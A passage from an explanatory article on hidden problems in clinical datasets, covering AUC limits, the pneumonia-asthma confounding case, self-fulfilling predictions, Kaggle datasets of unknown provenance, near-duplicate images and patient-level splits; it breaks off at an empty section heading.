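# Finding hidden problems in clinical datasets before deployment, and why not every failure can be anticipated

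## Clinical datasets and what a test score leaves out

A clinical dataset is a collection of patient records gathered in one place and put into one format, usually for research or to train a predictive model. Here, a predictive model is a program that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk, such as the risk of dying in hospital or of having pneumonia. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, most often to predict how inpatients would fare, according to the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025). Most hospitals checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of the models they used.

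Developers usually check a model's accuracy by testing it on patients whose data they kept out of training. This test is useful, but a model can score well on it and still go on to harm people, because the test data come from the same records as the training data and have the same faults.

### From a hospital visit to a row of data

Most clinical data are collected for purposes other than research. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Real-World Data* (2024) cautions drug companies that electronic health care data "were not developed for research purposes". Insurance claims are filed so that care is paid for. Electronic health records are kept so that staff can treat patients, and they are also used for billing and for auditing clinical practice.

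MIMIC-IV is a public database of admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts, and an invented patient can illustrate how records enter a database built the same way. A 71-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever and a cough. The front desk registers her age and sex. A doctor orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, and the ordering system stores the time of each order. The laboratory returns its values. After she goes home, a trained coder reads the signed notes and assigns up to 39 diagnosis codes for the bill. Johnson and colleagues point out that the billing department has little reason to rank those codes by true importance. The woman dies four months after going home, and the database includes the date because the team that built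 it matched patients against the state death registry by name, birth date and social security number.

These facts sit in separate tables, and two identifiers, one for the patient and one for the admission, tie them together. A researcher who wants to predict death within a year of a pneumonia admission joins the tables and gets one row:

| Column | Value | Where it came from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
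| Pneumonia code | yes | coder, after discharge | puts her in the dataset |
| Age | 71 | front desk | input and attribute |
| Lactate (blood test) | 3.1 | laboratory | input |
| Albumin (blood test) | blank | nobody ordered it | input |
| X-ray machine | portable | image file | attribute |
| Died within a year | yes | death registry | label |

The inputs are the data the model uses, and the label is the value it learns to predict. An attribute is any recorded fact about the patient or about how staff collected the data, such as age, hospital or scanner. A column can be both an input and an attribute. An attribute that isn't an input can still leave traces in the inputs, as a scanner does in its images.

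The row describes both the patient and what the staff did. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the reasons the albumin value could be blank: the test was not clinically indicated, the patient was less ill than others, resources were short, or another institution had already run it. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that a health record documents what happened and when, but not why.

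Clinical records partly reflect the staff's decisions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used a year of records from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study how common laboratory tests predicted survival three years later. For 233 of 272 tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did, presumably because staff who order a blood test at three in the morning are worried about the patient.

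The amount of data in a patient's record can also reflect how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, grouping them by the physical-status class that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe illness, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. So a researcher who cleans a dataset by keeping only patients with plenty of results unintentionally selects for sicker patients.

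### Training, the held-out test and AUC

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the labels in the training data. For a yes-or-no label, the most common measure of how good the predictions are is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC or called the c statistic). It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it.

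A case with five patients shows the arithmetic. Two of them died, and the model had given them risks of 0.80 and 0.30. Three survived, with risks of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. Matching each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The patient at 0.80 ranks above all three survivors. The patient at 0.30 ranks above two of them and below the one at 0.50. That makes five correct pairs out of six, and an AUC of 0.83. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) gives the general formula, which is the same count:

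AUC = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The AUC depends only on the order of the estimated risks, not on their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on new patients. If all its estimates were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUC would not change. They add that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, because the measure doesn't account for the harm a wrong decision causes.

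The score also depends on which patients the developers use to measure it. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for other patients, which statisticians call overfitting, and its score on that same data will then be too high. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this effect. They drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and trained models to predict death using four clinical variables and ten columns of random noise. A model trained on the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. Models trained on small samples, and scored on those same samples, had AUCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1.

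Developers therefore hold out some of the records, commonly at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out records. Collins and colleagues are unenthusiastic about random splits, which waste data in a small dataset and reveal little in a large one. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, where each part of the dataset serves in turn as the test set. They also object to calling the two parts of a split "independent", as authors often do, because both come from the same dataset.

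### A fault that both halves share

When training and test patients are drawn at random from one sample, they come from the same population, so nothing systematic differs between them, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains. The test therefore estimates average performance on more data of the same kind. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee any level of performance once the data change.

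In an invented example, a hospital assembles chest X-rays from equal numbers of patients with and without pneumonia. Staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine stamps a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark appears on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the others. A shadow on the lung, which is a real medical sign, appears on 70% of the pneumonia images and 30% of the others. Within each group, the mark and the shadow occur independently.

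The best ranking for these data puts every image with the mark above every image without it, and uses the shadow only to order the images within those two groups. Suppose training produces a model that ranks images this way, and a second hospital buys it. That hospital has the same portable machines but uses them for half of its ill patients and half of its healthy ones, so the mark there is unrelated to illness.

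| Model's ranking, highest risk first | Hospital 1: pneumonia | Hospital 1: no pneumonia | Hospital 2: pneumonia | Hospital 2: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and shadow | 63 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| Mark only | 27 | 7 | 15 | 35 |
| Shadow only | 7 | 27 | 35 | 15 |
| Neither | 3 | 63 | 15 | 35 |

Pairing each of 100 patients who have pneumonia with each of 100 who don't makes 10,000 pairs. At the first hospital, the model gets 9,360 of them right, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.94. A random split gives both halves about the same proportions of marks and shadows, so the held-out test also gives an AUC of about 0.94, as do a new random split and cross-validation. Ten times as many X-rays from the same hospital would only make the developers more certain of that figure. At the second hospital, the same model gets 6,000 pairs right, for an AUC of 0.60.

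A simpler model that used only the shadow would score 0.70 at both hospitals. Developers who chose between the two models by held-out score would pick the one that scored 0.94, and the second hospital would get the model that performs worse there.

A much-reused public collection of children's chest X-rays contains something close to this. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia from file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of pneumonia and normal cases it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images but 0.496 on the collection's official test set, which the same group showed to differ measurably from the training images.

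Whoever prepared the training images evidently stored or processed the two classes differently, though the published metadata don't show how. The result does not prove that any particular image model relies on the difference. The eight pretrained networks that Vangala and colleagues fine-tuned on the pictures themselves still had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97 on the official test set, so the pictures contain a real signal. But the fault was found only because the collection happened to include a test set without it. Some research groups have pooled all the images and split them again at random, which can put the same file signature in both the training and test sets.

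### What counts as a hidden dataset problem

A hidden dataset problem is a property of a dataset that makes a model unfit for its intended use without lowering the model's score on held-out data. The stamped mark is one example. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe how an unrepresentative dataset can amplify a bias during training and hide it during testing. They conclude that the best time to look for such problems is before anyone trains or tests a model.

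Whether a pattern in a dataset is a problem depends on how the model trained on it will be used. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) discusses a model of death from pneumonia that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. He judges it a good model for a health insurer, but thinks the same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide admissions.

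Ordinary random error is different. A nurse who occasionally mistypes a temperature adds a little noise to the data, which tends to lower the held-out score. Chance also moves the score when the test set is small. Vangala and colleagues used 618 test images, which gave a typical AUC a margin of about 0.02 either way. More data would shrink that margin but would not fix the problem with the stamp.

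A weak model is not a hidden problem either. Anyone thinking of buying the shadow-only model can see from its held-out score of 0.70 that it is mediocre.

A model trained on sound data can also fail because the world changes after release. The admissions in MIMIC-IV carry diagnosis codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases up to 2015 and from the tenth revision after that. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* uses this change to study how data drift. A model trained only on the older codes would have met unfamiliar ones in 2016, even if the older records had no errors. If a dataset spans both periods, though, the change can be found before release. A random split mixes the two periods into both the training and test sets, so the test score may not reveal the change, but plotting the codes by year does.

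Caruana opens with a thought experiment in which a state-of-the-art model, built on data from a million patients with thousands of good clinical inputs, reaches a test AUC of 0.95. He argues that it isn't safe to use on real patients unless a human expert can understand the model and edit it first. He then asks the harder question of what other bad patterns remain after the experts have repaired the one they noticed. For clinical datasets, this raises the questions of which hidden problems people can find before they release a dataset or a model built on it, and which they will miss however carefully they look.

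The known problems take several forms. Some patterns in the records are true but misleading because treatment has already changed the outcome. Some datasets contain records of unknown origin, duplicate patients, or information that no one would have when making the prediction. Labels can be wrong or measure something other than the illness. A model can rely on a shortcut, a signal like the stamped mark that predicts the label but has no medical connection to it. A good average score can hide poor performance on a group of patients.

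## True patterns that mislead: the pneumonia and asthma case

A well-known example of a true but misleading pattern comes from a 1990s University of Pittsburgh project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, and home treatment costs less and is more comfortable for patients.

### The study

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe the data in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. The company MediQual had collected records from 78 US hospitals, mainly to calculate death rates adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. The researchers selected the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia in the late 1980s. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that they knew or suspected were related to death, including age, blood pressure,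 blood tests, X-ray findings and chronic diseases such as asthma. The label was death in hospital, which occurred in 1,542 patients (10.86%).

The researchers trained models on 9,847 of these patients, picked at random, and tested them on the other 4,352. They compared eight methods. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each finding. A neural network passes the findings through layers of adjustable weights. A nearest-neighbour method looks up the 400 most similar past patients and counts how many died. A rule learner produces if-then statements. The other four were a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods based on causal discovery, and a kind of decision tree called a hierarchical mixture of experts.

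Cooper and colleagues wanted to find patients who could stay at home, so they counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the whole range examined, from the safest 10% to the safest 60%.

The neural network had only a small lead on these patients, though later accounts describe it as the most accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on this dataset, and by 0.09 (0.86 to 0.77) on another pneumonia dataset from the same project.

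### The asthma rule

People can read the rules that a rule learner produces. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example from the pneumonia data, a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. According to Caruana, who trained the neural network as a graduate student, the rule learner also produced a stranger rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither of the two 1990s papers prints this rule, so the story rests on his later accounts. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), he said that the asthmatics had almost half the other patients' chance of dying.

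The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the doctors thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they notice trouble early and reach a doctor sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

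That explanation is plausible, but it was the doctors' judgement, and Caruana doesn't describe testing it against the records. The way patients entered the database could also have contributed, because it contained only people who had been in hospital. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution and sent other people with equally mild pneumonia home, the asthmatics in the database would have been less ill to begin with. Their death rate would then look low even if the extra care had achieved nothing. The two explanations imply different dangers for an asthmatic sent home, and the death rates alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

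Nobody could read the neural network's roughly 600 weights in the same way, but the team assumed that it had learned the same pattern. They could retrain it without asthmatics, drop the asthma column, or relabel every asthmatic as having died. They were more worried that it might have learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the pattern was in a single weight that someone could change by hand. A 2015 re-analysis with a readable model supported the team's worry about other misleading patterns.

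### What such a model would recommend

Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 9,000 without. The asthmatics all received intensive care, and 5% of them died, compared with 11% of the other patients. If the hospital had sent the asthmatics home, 20% of them would have died.

A model trained on these outcomes estimates a risk of 5% for an asthmatic and 11% for anyone else. Suppose the hospital frees beds by sending home everyone whose estimated risk is below 6%. It would send home all the asthmatics and keep everyone else. Of the next 1,000 asthmatics, 200 would die instead of 50.

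Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out asthmatics also received intensive care and died at the same 5% rate. The dangerous model even scores higher. With asthma as the only input, a model that ranks asthmatics as lower risk has an AUC of 0.53, while one that ranks them as higher risk, as admissions decisions require, has an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

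Data quality checks don't find the problem either, because the data are accurate. An auditor could pull every chart and confirm that the patients had asthma and pneumonia and survived. Testing the model at another hospital would probably not help, since doctors there also treat asthmatics with care, and MediQual's data already came from 23 states.

The label mixes the effect of the illness with the effect of the treatment, a problem known as confounding by treatment. Finding it takes medical knowledge as well as data. If the asthmatics had about half the death rate of the other patients, a simple table of death rates by chronic disease would have shown the difference before anyone trained a model. A doctor reading that table could then ask what care the asthmatics had received and whether using the model would take that care away.

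### The same model at an insurer and at an admissions desk

Caruana considers such a model suitable for an insurer, which might want to know how many pneumonia patients will survive so that it can set money aside for their care next year. The insurer doesn't change how anyone is treated. In the invented example, it should plan for 950 surviving asthmatics, which matches the model's 5% risk of death. If someone "corrected" the risk to 20%, the insurer would plan for only 800 and set aside too little money.

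Using the model's estimate to decide whom to admit changes the care that made the estimate accurate. The model predicts how likely a patient is to die if she is treated as usual, but the staff need to know what will happen if she isn't.

A dataset's documentation can prevent some of this harm by stating which uses the data support. For the Pittsburgh data, it could state that the data support estimates of the risk of dying in hospital under the care that US hospitals gave in the late 1980s, but don't directly support decisions about who can go home.

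### Why deleting the asthma column need not help

The simplest repair would be to delete the asthma column before training. Caruana and colleagues listed this as one possible repair in 2015, but in 2017 Caruana said that removing such variables does not solve the problem. Good reasons support the later view.

Other columns can also reveal that a patient has asthma. The variables listed by Cooper and colleagues include ten chronic diseases, one of which is asthma, and a count of how many of the ten each patient had. Anyone who deletes only the asthma column can still recover it by subtraction. If the count is three and the other nine columns show two diseases, the third is asthma. A flexible model can learn to do the same. The list also includes wheezing, a weaker clue to asthma.

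Even if the remaining data gave no clue that a patient had asthma, the estimates for asthmatics would still be too low. Without any information about asthma, the model in the invented example would give everyone the overall death rate, 10.4%. That is better than 5%, but only about half of the 20% risk that asthmatics face at home. A model with more inputs would give some asthmatics even lower estimates. For example, a young asthmatic with good blood tests would get the same estimate as a similar patient without asthma, which could easily fall below the 6% cut-off.

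Deleting the asthma column also makes the problem harder to see. Caruana recommends keeping the column and using a model that people can read, so that an expert can find the asthma effect and change it. The expert still has to decide what to change it to. Setting the weight in a logistic regression to zero treats asthmatics like otherwise similar patients, which has the same weakness as deletion. Making the weight positive means choosing a number, and the expert can't estimate that number from hospital records in which every asthmatic received intensive care.

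### Test orders as traces of care

The care patients receive affects a model's inputs as well as its labels. Agniel and colleagues studied two Boston hospitals and found that the timing of a blood test often predicts survival better than the result. They examined the white blood cell count in detail. A very low or very high count can be a sign of serious illness. For each patient who had the test, they picked one count at random from a single year and checked whether the hospital's records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

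| When staff ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| At least a year after the last count | abnormally low | 97.4% |
| Less than a day after the last count | normal | 78.9% |

A patient with a normal result at four in the morning was more likely to die than a patient with an abnormal result in the afternoon. A test repeated within a day is also a sign of illness. Some orders are instead a sign of better health. Patients who had their cholesterol measured tended to live longer than those who did not, because doctors at these hospitals usually order that test at routine check-ups.

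Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models because they wanted to compare timing with results, not to predict survival well. They also note that some blood values vary naturally over the day, so doctors' decisions don't account for all of the effect of timing.

They object to calling these effects noise or a data-quality problem, because the effects contain information that can improve a model. That is fair if the model will be used where its data came from and the routines there stay the same. But they add that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Suppose another hospital draws blood from every inpatient at four in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A model that had learned to associate that hour with danger would overestimate the risk of the whole ward. A signal that exists because a doctor was already worried is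 also of little use in a model meant to alert doctors to patients they have overlooked.

Removing the times from the data doesn't remove all of the signal, because blank values also reflect the staff's decisions. Zheng (2026) warns in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* that large models pretrained on raw records risk absorbing the judgements behind those records. In the pneumonia database, nobody could tell which values were missing because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, MediQual recorded a zero both when a finding was normal and when the medical record did not mention it.

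One way to check for this problem is to train a model only on which tests staff ordered and when, leaving out every result. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, much of the full model's accuracy may come from the staff's decisions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses of this general kind because patients with more severe disease are tested more often.

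### Self-fulfilling predictions

A hospital that sent its asthmatics home could at least discover the mistake afterwards, because the model would have predicted a 5% death rate and the actual rate would be 20%. A mistake in the opposite direction is harder to discover, because accurate models can make harmful predictions come true, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) showed.

Another invented hospital gives intensive care to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are frail. Despite the treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 10% of the other 800 die. A model trained on these records predicts a 60% risk of death for the frail patients and a 10% risk for the others, with an AUC of 0.75.

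The hospital is short of beds, so staff stop offering intensive care to anyone with an estimated risk above 50%. Without it, 90% of the frail patients die. Among the next 1,000 patients, 180 frail patients die instead of 120, while nothing changes for the others. When the developers test the model on these new patients, its AUC has risen to 0.83 because the 60 additional deaths were all among people it had rated as high risk.

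Comparing estimated and actual death rates would show a gap, since the model predicted that 60% of the frail patients would die and 90% did. But the staff could easily conclude that these patients were even sicker than they had thought. If the developers then retrained the model on the new records, its estimate would rise to 90% and the gap would disappear. The new records would also make intensive care for frail patients look pointless, although it had been saving 60 of every 200.

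Most US hospitals now use predictive models, so in any dataset that includes recent patients, some outcomes may partly result from an earlier model's predictions. An auditor needs to know which models the hospital was using, when it introduced them, and how staff responded to them.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

One could object that all of these examples come from asking the wrong question. Someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs two estimates, the risk of death in hospital and the risk of death at home. A model that gave both would show that asthmatics are much more likely to die at home than in hospital, and that the frail patients benefit from intensive care. On this view, the remedy is to predict outcomes under a stated treatment, and looking for strange patterns in the data is a distraction.

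The objection is right about what the decision requires, and the Pittsburgh researchers understood this. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption their approach needed, which was that a patient with a very low probability of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had listed the same assumption as a limitation two years earlier. If the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is correct, the assumption fails for asthmatics.

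Suitable data are hard to get. The dataset must include similar patients who received each treatment, and the Pittsburgh database had no one treated at home. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana uses the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff follow that policy without exception, no analysis of the hospital's records can estimate what would happen to those patients without the aspirin.

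The cleanest solution would be to assign patients to hospital or home at random. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would have admitted.

That leaves records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment. These records are subject to confounding in the strict sense, in which a third factor creates an association between two things by influencing both. Suppose doctors send home the 50 mildest cases among 1,000 asthmatics, and one of them dies. The death rate is then 2% at home, compared with about 5% in hospital. Home looks safer only because these patients were mildly ill, which both led doctors to send them home and made them more likely to survive. Correcting for this would require data on everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, including things a doctor noticed at the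 bedside and never wrote down. It would also require records of when each treatment began and what it consisted of.

Cooper and colleagues planned to take this route, using a separate study that had followed pneumonia patients both in and out of hospital. They also proposed a trial that would give a random selection of doctors access to the model. All the doctors would still choose the treatment, so none would have to send a patient home against their own judgement. The result would support the model if doctors with access sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the others. However, such a trial can't begin until a model is ready for doctors to use.

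## Data of unknown origin, duplicates and leakage

The Pittsburgh researchers could ask doctors to explain the asthma pattern because they knew whose records they had. Many people who train clinical models know far less about their data. Provenance is the record of where, when, how and why someone collected the data, and from whom.

Duplication means that the same patient, scan or photograph appears in a dataset more than once. Leakage means that the training or test data contain information the model would not have once deployed, or that the two sets overlap.

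Unknown origin, duplicates and leakage can occur separately. A hospital can document its data perfectly and still cause leakage by including a column that staff fill in after the patient has died. A table of made-up patients may contain no duplicates. A duplicate causes leakage only if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. If both copies are in the training data, that patient counts twice. Poor records of where data came from make duplicates and leakage harder to find, because nobody can look up which images show the same person or when a value entered the record.

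### Two Kaggle datasets and 125 studies

Kaggle is a website where users share datasets and compete to build models. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student, was looking there for clinical data when he found that he couldn't tell where some popular datasets had come from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them. One, for predicting stroke, covers about 5,000 people and has columns such as body mass index, marital status and heart disease. The other, for predicting diabetes, covers 100,000 people.

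They checked Kaggle's pages against nine items on data provenance from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, and found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Gibson's university, QUT (2026), gives the score as 0 out of 9. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, a report from Estonia's public broadcaster, the person who uploaded the stroke table said it came from a confidential source, and the diabetes table's uploader cited privacy rules and declined to name a source.

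Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models on these two tables. Of these, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Eleven models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still publicly available. One model appears in a medical device patent.

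Thin evidence suggests that three other models were used clinically. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reports on the papers' claims in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. One paper stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its research team was introducing the model at a local heart clinic. Nobody has established how many patients these models affected or whether any came to harm.

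The papers also made each other look more credible. Eighty-six review articles included at least one of the models, and few readers of a review check the data behind each study. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, publicly questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted that paper. In July 2026 another group defended its use of the stroke table by pointing out that more than 100 articles had used it. The group took that number from the research warning against the table, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

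By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles. The stroke table remained online.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where data come from, and that the two datasets don't break its terms of service. It called synthetic data, meaning records that a program generates, "entirely legitimate" for benchmarking and development, but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". This distinction is reasonable, because checking that a program runs or comparing the speed of two algorithms doesn't require data from real patients. One engineer whose model was among the 125 similarly defended her team's work, saying that they had only been testing a method. But this defence doesn't apply to the articles that recommended their models for patients, and it works only if users can tell that the data may be synthetic. Kaggle told Gibson it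 was working on ways to make that clearer.

### Tracing the source

An auditor should start by asking who collected the data and then contact that person or institution. A citation to an earlier paper isn't enough, because that paper may have used the same downloaded file. Several of the stroke papers named different sources: clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers, and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. An auditor who had read only one of these papers might have accepted the source it named.

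A reverse image search can find earlier copies of a photograph online. Barnett and Gibson ran one on a different Kaggle collection, which was described as 1,024 photographs of different patients with facial droop and which researchers had used to train a stroke detector. The search turned up Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, and some people appeared more than once. Many others had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. Barnett matched four photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal. Kaggle did not act when he reported that the collection was scientifically worthless, but removed it after the journal complained about copyright.

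Labels need a source as well. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported that a model can predict blood type from fingerprints. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), these papers seem to rely on fingerprint images that never came with blood type information. The fingerprints may well be real, so an auditor who traced only the images would have missed the problem.

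### Signs of trouble in a table

If the source of a dataset can't be traced, counting the distinct values in each column may still show that something is wrong, and it takes only one line of code. The diabetes table has only 18 different blood glucose values for 100,000 people. Laboratories usually report glucose to the nearest milligram per decilitre, so 100,000 real patients should produce well over a hundred different values.

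Both tables also had very few missing values. Barnett found this suspicious because real patients miss appointments and drop out of studies. A complete table can also mean that someone filled the gaps, as MediQual did by entering zeros in the Pittsburgh data. Checking whether one value in a column is far more common than the rest can help reveal this. Impossible values are another sign, such as a discharge dated before the admission or a living patient with a blood pressure of zero.

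Repeated rows are harder to interpret. Gibson and colleagues found thousands of them, but two different patients can have identical rows if a table has few columns and coarse values. Suppose the columns allow a million equally likely combinations. The expected number of matching pairs is then the number of pairs of patients divided by a million, which is about 12 for 5,000 patients and about 5,000 for 100,000 patients. Real patients cluster around common values, which raises the number. Thousands of repeats in a table of 100,000 people are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and weaker than the 18 glucose values, which are hard to explain innocently.

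None of these signs proves that someone invented the data. An uploader could have rounded real glucose results, deleted incomplete records and merged overlapping files. Gibson and colleagues concluded only that they could not verify the data as authentic, and that nobody should use them for research or practice. Their advice holds even if the patients were real, because a doctor would still not know which country, decade or kind of clinic the model's risk estimates apply to.

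Fabricated data can also pass statistical checks, which is a bigger limitation. Anyone who wants to fake a dataset well can add plausible gaps and a full range of glucose values. The checks catch careless fabrication, but only the source can confirm that the patients existed. Testing on held-out data doesn't help either. If a formula that ties stroke to age generated the table, a model can learn the formula and score well on the held-out rows.

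### Near-duplicate images

Exact copies of a file are easy to find because they have the same checksum, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. But saving a photograph in another format or changing one pixel changes the checksum, so finding near-duplicates requires comparing the pictures themselves.

Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *From benchmark to user*, looked for duplicates across the training and test sets while auditing their own prototype for screening mouths from photographs. The dataset held 10,000 photographs, with 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 1,500 for testing. They shrank every photograph to a grey thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels and measured the average difference in brightness between each test thumbnail and each training thumbnail. They repeated the comparison for all eight ways of rotating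 and mirroring a square, kept the smallest difference for each pair, and flagged pairs below a fixed threshold. Then they checked the flagged pairs at full resolution.

Of the 1,500 test photographs, 259 (17.3%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. Comparing the images in their original orientation found only 124 of these, because the other 135 were mirrored or upside down. The figure of 259 is a minimum. Adjusting for brightness and contrast produced another 163 likely pairs, but with no clear line between copies and photographs that merely looked alike. None of the methods could recognise two separate photographs of the same sore.

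Removing these duplicates barely changed the test score, although one would expect them to have inflated it. Char and colleagues measured the score by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds and correctly names more of the visible conditions. It was 0.771 with all 1,500 photographs and 0.772 without the duplicates. Given the uncertainty in that difference, the duplicates could still have inflated the score by about 0.01, but not much more.

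The likely reason is that only 57 of the 259 pairs had identical labels on both copies, so a model that had memorised the training copy's label would often be marked wrong on the test copy. In the pairs where the model could have seen the photograph in the same orientation during training, its predictions agreed better with the training copy's labels, as expected if it had memorised them. In the remaining pairs the pattern reversed, and Char and colleagues have no explanation for that. They also didn't retrain the model without the duplicates, so nobody knows how it would have scored. If the copies' labels had matched, memorisation would probably have raised the score.

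### Mistakes in the audit itself

Char and colleagues published a list of their own errors, which is unusual and useful. Their first duplicate detector used a perceptual hash, a short code designed to be similar for images that look similar. It made errors that cancelled out, which can make a total look plausible. A programming error made the software skip a check for mirrored copies. A control experiment with three random draws gave a result that further draws overturned. Their first submission stated that the prototype had never been publicly deployed, although a demonstration had been online since December 2025.

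Before relying on a duplicate detector, an auditor can test it with copies of a few hundred training images. The auditor mirrors, rotates, crops and brightens the copies, adds them to the test set and counts how many the detector finds. This would show, for example, whether the detector misses mirrored images.

Some of the prototype's worst faults were outside the data, so checking the dataset could not have revealed them. The application listed the condition names in a different order from the model, so 73% of the findings it displayed had the wrong name. Another component, which was supposed to reject photographs that didn't show a mouth, rejected 51% of the photographs with ulcers, although the model's own score on ulcers was excellent. Char and colleagues found both faults by running the test photographs through the whole application.

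### Splitting by patient

Different images of one patient can cause leakage even when no image is a copy. They share the same anatomy, and often the same scanner and label, so a model can do well on a test image by recognising the patient. Suppose each patient in a dataset has five images and the developers put a random 20% of all images in the test set. The probability that the other four images of a patient in the test set are also there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test image shows a patient who also appears in the training data.

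The remedy is to assign patients to the training and test sets at random and keep all of each patient's images in the same set. The same applies to repeated admissions and to the small tiles that pathology software cuts from one tissue slide.

Developers can easily undo a sound data split, as happened with the mouth-screening prototype's second model, which was for microscope images of tissue. Its dataset started from 228 images, and the hosting platform had added altered versions of the training images only. The developers then pooled all the images and split them again image by image, which left 96 of the 109 validation images with a version of the same original in the training set.

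Splitting by patient requires knowing which images belong to which patient. The mouth photographs came without patient identifiers, so users of that dataset can't split it this way. Whoever releases a dataset can prevent this problem by giving each patient an arbitrary code, which doesn't have to reveal their identity.

### Pooling public datasets

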